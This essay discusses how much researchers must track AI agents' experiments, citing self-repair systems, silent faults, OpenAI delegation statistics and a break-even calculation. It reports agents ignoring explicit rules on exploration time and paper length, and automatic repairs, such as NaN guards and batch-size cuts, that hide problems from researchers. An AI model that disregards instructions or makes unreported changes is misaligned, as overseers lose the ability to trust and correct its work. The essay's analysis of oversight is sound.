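Researchers spend time keeping track of agents' experiments partly in case they have to take over. If agents could find and repair every fault themselves, much of that time would be wasted. Researchers could then get by knowing as little about their runs as most programmers know about machine code.

### The case for giving it up

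Programmers once wrote instructions for the processor by hand, in assembly language, and had to keep track of where the processor held each number. Compilers now translate code from higher-level languages into those instructions, and few programmers look at the output. Giving up that knowledge has let them write much larger and more complex programs that still behave roughly as they intended. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use this history as an analogy for how AI could improve people's oversight of AI research.

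The head of a large laboratory already works at a distance from the experiments. They choose the questions, read the results and ask about anything odd, but don't know the batch size of last night's run. People generally consider this a sensible division of labor.

Agents may be easier to supervise from a distance than students. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and intermediate outputs, so their work can be easier to audit than a person's. Companies can also monitor agents continuously, which employees would not accept. If researchers can get a correct answer from the records in a minute, they have little reason to memorize it.

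There are signs of this shift at OpenAI. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. OpenAI reported in September that attendance had declined in 2026, and that one team had stopped holding sessions so it could work on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where questions increased to make up for the drop. Staff say that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure, so researchers are probably taking their problems to agents.

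The company's November report estimates how often agents finish a delegated task without help. According to The Rundown AI, the rate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did best at watching training runs, succeeding 79% of the time (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The mix of tasks changed, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. But better delegation also reduces the number of takeovers, so it too supports the case that researchers need this awareness less.

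### Experiments that repair themselves

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a system that repaired many of its own failures. Two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. The system completed 10,469 experiments in 27 days, or nearly 390 a day. Reading every record, at three minutes each, would have taken more than 19 hours a day.

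When an experiment crashed, the system saved the error trace, a list of the function calls that led to the crash. A language model used the trace to diagnose the cause and propose a small patch, and the system put the experiment back in the queue. It attempted 64 repairs, and 52 of them worked the first time.

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that tries to improve on the results of published AI papers. One of its eight agents watches long experiments and intervenes when they get stuck, and another repairs failures. A supervising agent enforces rules against invalid gains, such as those from leaked test data or from changing how the score is measured. The system found better-performing models for 105 papers, taking about five hours per paper.

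These systems save people a great deal of tedious work, but each automatic repair is a change the researcher may not know about. In the dashcam project, a common repair when a processor ran out of memory was to reduce the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update. With 1,200 training videos, halving the batch size from 64 to 32 raises the number of updates per pass through the data from about 19 to about 38. Large models run out of memory first. If the system halves the batch size only for them, the large and small models being compared also differ in batch size.

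Another common repair was to add guards against NaN ("not a number"), the value a program produces when a calculation has no valid result. A training run can produce NaNs when it diverges because its learning rate is too high. If a guard skips the invalid updates, the run may finish with an ordinary score, and the researcher doesn't learn that the learning rate was too high. The autopilot that compensated for a failing engine similarly hid the problem from its pilot.

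A researcher needs to know which of the 52 successful repairs affect a comparison they are about to rely on, but doesn't need to hear about every repair as it happens. The system should therefore mark every repaired run in the results table and show which settings changed.

### Faults that caused no crash

The repair process began only when an experiment failed, and the most damaging faults in the dashcam project caused no failures. The evaluation program loaded the wrong definitions of the data split, so the system scored 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set. Something very similar happens in Kim and Ailamaki's invented story. Another fault made the program ignore the loss function named in the configuration. A third made it average the video frames when the configuration specified a method that learns which frames matter.

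The agents wrote the configurations and read the scores, but they could not verify that the code followed the configurations. By Li's count, silent misconfigurations affected about 8,975 experiments before people debugged them. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925, where 1 is perfect, as people fixed four faults over three days. Li concludes that these fixes, rather than the agents' search, drove most of the convergence toward better scores over the whole project.

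A person who traced a single run from its configuration to its score might have found at least one of these faults in the first week, without having to follow 10,469 experiments. An agent or an ordinary program could also do some of this tracing, and Li recommends automatic tests that verify configurations. Newer agents might also have found the faults without being asked. The project is strong evidence against relying on crash repair alone, but weaker evidence that a person has to do the checking.

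Silent errors also turned up when an agent rewrote bayesm, a statistics package, in the programming language Rust. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, the new version was two to twenty times as fast, but two of its more advanced methods were wrong at first, and this was hard to tell from the results. In one, the program used the reciprocal of a control parameter, so a value of 4 would have acted as 0.25. A test that happened to set the parameter to 1 would have missed this, because 1 is its own reciprocal. Researchers found a separate bug only by running a calibration test on thousands of synthetic datasets. Designing such a test requires knowing how a correct method behaves, but not what the agent changed.

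### How often people still step in

OpenAI's own figures show that agents still depended on people. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. An intervention may be as small as a one-line correction, but the researcher had to know enough to make it, and some of those tasks might have failed without it.

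Performance also varies a lot by type of work. Agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. They succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks, but if a researcher delegates five of these overnight, and each has an independent 79% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.79⁵, or about 31%. A failure might be a false alarm or a late report rather than a missed fault.

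The success rates also give little information about errors that nobody notices. For the figures in the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to determine whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. A classifier could easily mistake a run with the wrong data split for a success, as could a researcher.

A higher success rate doesn't guarantee fewer failures for each researcher either. At a 23% success rate, agents fail to finish 77 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and at 46% they fail to finish 54. So a researcher who delegates more than about 1.43 times as many of these tasks as before has more failures to deal with. Use of agents at OpenAI grew by much more than that in 2026, although OpenAI hasn't said how much of the growth was in tasks of this length.

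OpenAI's researchers value agents highly but don't trust everything they produce. In interviews for the November report, they criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop," or careless, low-quality output. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

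### Where the comparisons break down

A compiler follows the exact rules of a programming language. Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare, though they can cause subtle problems. An agent works from instructions such as "compare these five learning rates," which don't specify which version of the data to use or what to do if a processor runs out of memory. The agent has to decide these things itself, and may decide differently the next time.

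Programmers who ignore machine code also have their source code, which states what the program is supposed to do, but researchers who ignore an agent's changes may have nothing comparable. The *LoopTitan* team wrote down which differences between runs were allowed and had a program check every run, which brought them closer to the programmers' position. With a specification and an independent check, a researcher can reasonably stop reading individual configurations. But someone has to create both, and the check covers only what the specification mentions.

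The comparison with research directors also fails, because a director who doesn't know the details relies on a student or engineer who does and who can explain them when something goes wrong. If an agent replaces the student or engineer, there may be no person who knows the details. The agent can answer questions about its work, but the director needs some way to tell whether the answers are right.

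*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement much like the director's. Agents received the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, $3,000 of AI usage and access to processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

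The agents also lost track of their own projects. Both used less than half of their AI budget, although they could check their spending at any time and had instructions to use what remained. They rushed through the exploratory stage in a few hours and stopped with hours to spare, even though their papers didn't meet their own standard for success. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be. So an agent, like a person, can have access to the facts of a project and still fail to act on them.

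These results support both sides of the argument. The graders could tell that the papers were poor without having followed the agents' runs, so a person can judge research without knowing the details of every run. But they knew what good work would look like because they had spent months on the same questions. Checking in earlier might also have helped. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterward, and a director who looked in on the second day could have sent them back to those aims.

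Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, and nearly all the same problems appeared when one project was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models are now several versions old. Newer agents may manage their time much better, but the people relying on them will still need some way to check whether they do.

### A break-even calculation

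Even if awareness is useful, it may not be worth what it costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping up with the agents takes a researcher half an hour a day and makes each takeover five hours shorter. If takeovers happen *p* times per working day, keeping up saves 5*p* hours a day. It pays for itself when

5*p* > 0.5, or *p* > 0.1.

Researchers should keep up with the agents' work if they have to take over more than once every ten working days. This includes a researcher who steps in once a week but not one who does so once a month.

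The calculation omits errors that nobody notices, because these never lead to a takeover. Suppose a silent fault appears once every 40 working days, and the researcher wastes 60 hours on work based on the faulty results. If keeping up raises the chance of catching the fault in time by 30 percentage points, it saves another 0.3 × 60 / 40 = 0.45 hours a day. This is nearly as much time as keeping up takes, and one takeover every 100 working days would make up the difference.

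| Time between takeovers | Hours saved per takeover | Hours saved per day from silent faults | Total saved per day | Worth half an hour a day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 working days | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 10 working days | 5 | 0 | 0.50 | Breaks even |
| 20 working days | 5 | 0 | 0.25 | No |
| 20 working days | 5 | 0.45 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 20 working days | 12 | 0 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 20 working days | 2 | 0 | 0.10 | No |

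Nobody has measured the 30-point improvement, and it may be much too high. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people failed to fix most of the silent defects, although they usually did some checking. If keeping up improved the chance of catching a fault by only 5 points, it would save less than five minutes a day by catching silent faults. With a takeover every 20 days, keeping up would then no longer be worth half an hour.

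The calculation also doesn't account for improvements in the agents. As they improve, takeovers should become rarer, which weakens the case for maintaining awareness. But agents will tend to solve the easy problems first and leave people with the hard ones, as Bainbridge observed of automated plants. If awareness then saves 12 hours per takeover instead of five, it is worth having even at one takeover every 20 days. Better agents could also reduce the time awareness saves by briefing the researcher accurately when something breaks. If awareness then saves only two hours, it is worth having only when takeovers come more often than once every four days.

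Agents might also shorten the half hour by preparing a reliable ten-minute update. Ten minutes a day adds up to five hours over 30 working days, so one five-hour saving in that period would make up for the time spent. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could use the time they save on routine work for more oversight, but warn that people might instead use it to speed up AI development, which could increase the need for oversight.

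### What researchers can delegate

Researchers can most safely give up knowledge that they can recover quickly from a source the agent didn't write. There is little point in remembering which runs are active, for example, because the job scheduler can list them in seconds. The same applies to library versions and most settings, provided run records store them and a program checks for unexpected differences. Without reliable records, a researcher who forgets these details may not be able to recover them.

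Researchers can leave a repair to an agent if a failure would be obvious and easy to undo. An agent that fixes a crashed job and shows the change in the results table saves the researcher an interruption. The same agent should ask before changing anything that affects which runs are comparable. In an example from Anthropic that The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data-processing pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer has only that decision to make, but needs to know what else uses the pipeline to make it well.

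Researchers can more easily give up detailed knowledge of code when someone can check the results independently. OpenAI published AI-generated mathematical results on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. Mathematicians can check a published proof without knowing how anyone found it. An accuracy score is harder to check, because a score from a contaminated test looks like any other score.

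Researchers should be slowest to give up their understanding of how the data is split, how the program calculates the score, and what each comparison holds constant. An error in any of these can invalidate hundreds of results without causing a crash, and a supervising agent might make the same mistake as the agent it supervises. Someone on the team should also know which decisions depend on which results, at least for the few results that determine what the project does next.

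Scientists already seem to divide their attention roughly according to how much expertise a task needs. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request called for more scientific expertise. The study covered chatbot conversations rather than overnight experiments, and some of the scientists may have checked other answers outside the chat.

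What researchers can safely delegate will change as agents improve, and a team can test this on its own project. It could plant ten silent faults, such as a mismatched data split or an ignored setting, in each part of a copy of the code and count how many the agents find without a hint. If the agents find all ten in the data-loading code but only four in the evaluation program, the researchers could shift time from checking the first to checking the second. Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, since agents that miss 20% of such faults still have about an 11% chance of finding all ten, so the team should repeat the test before it stops checking any part of the code.
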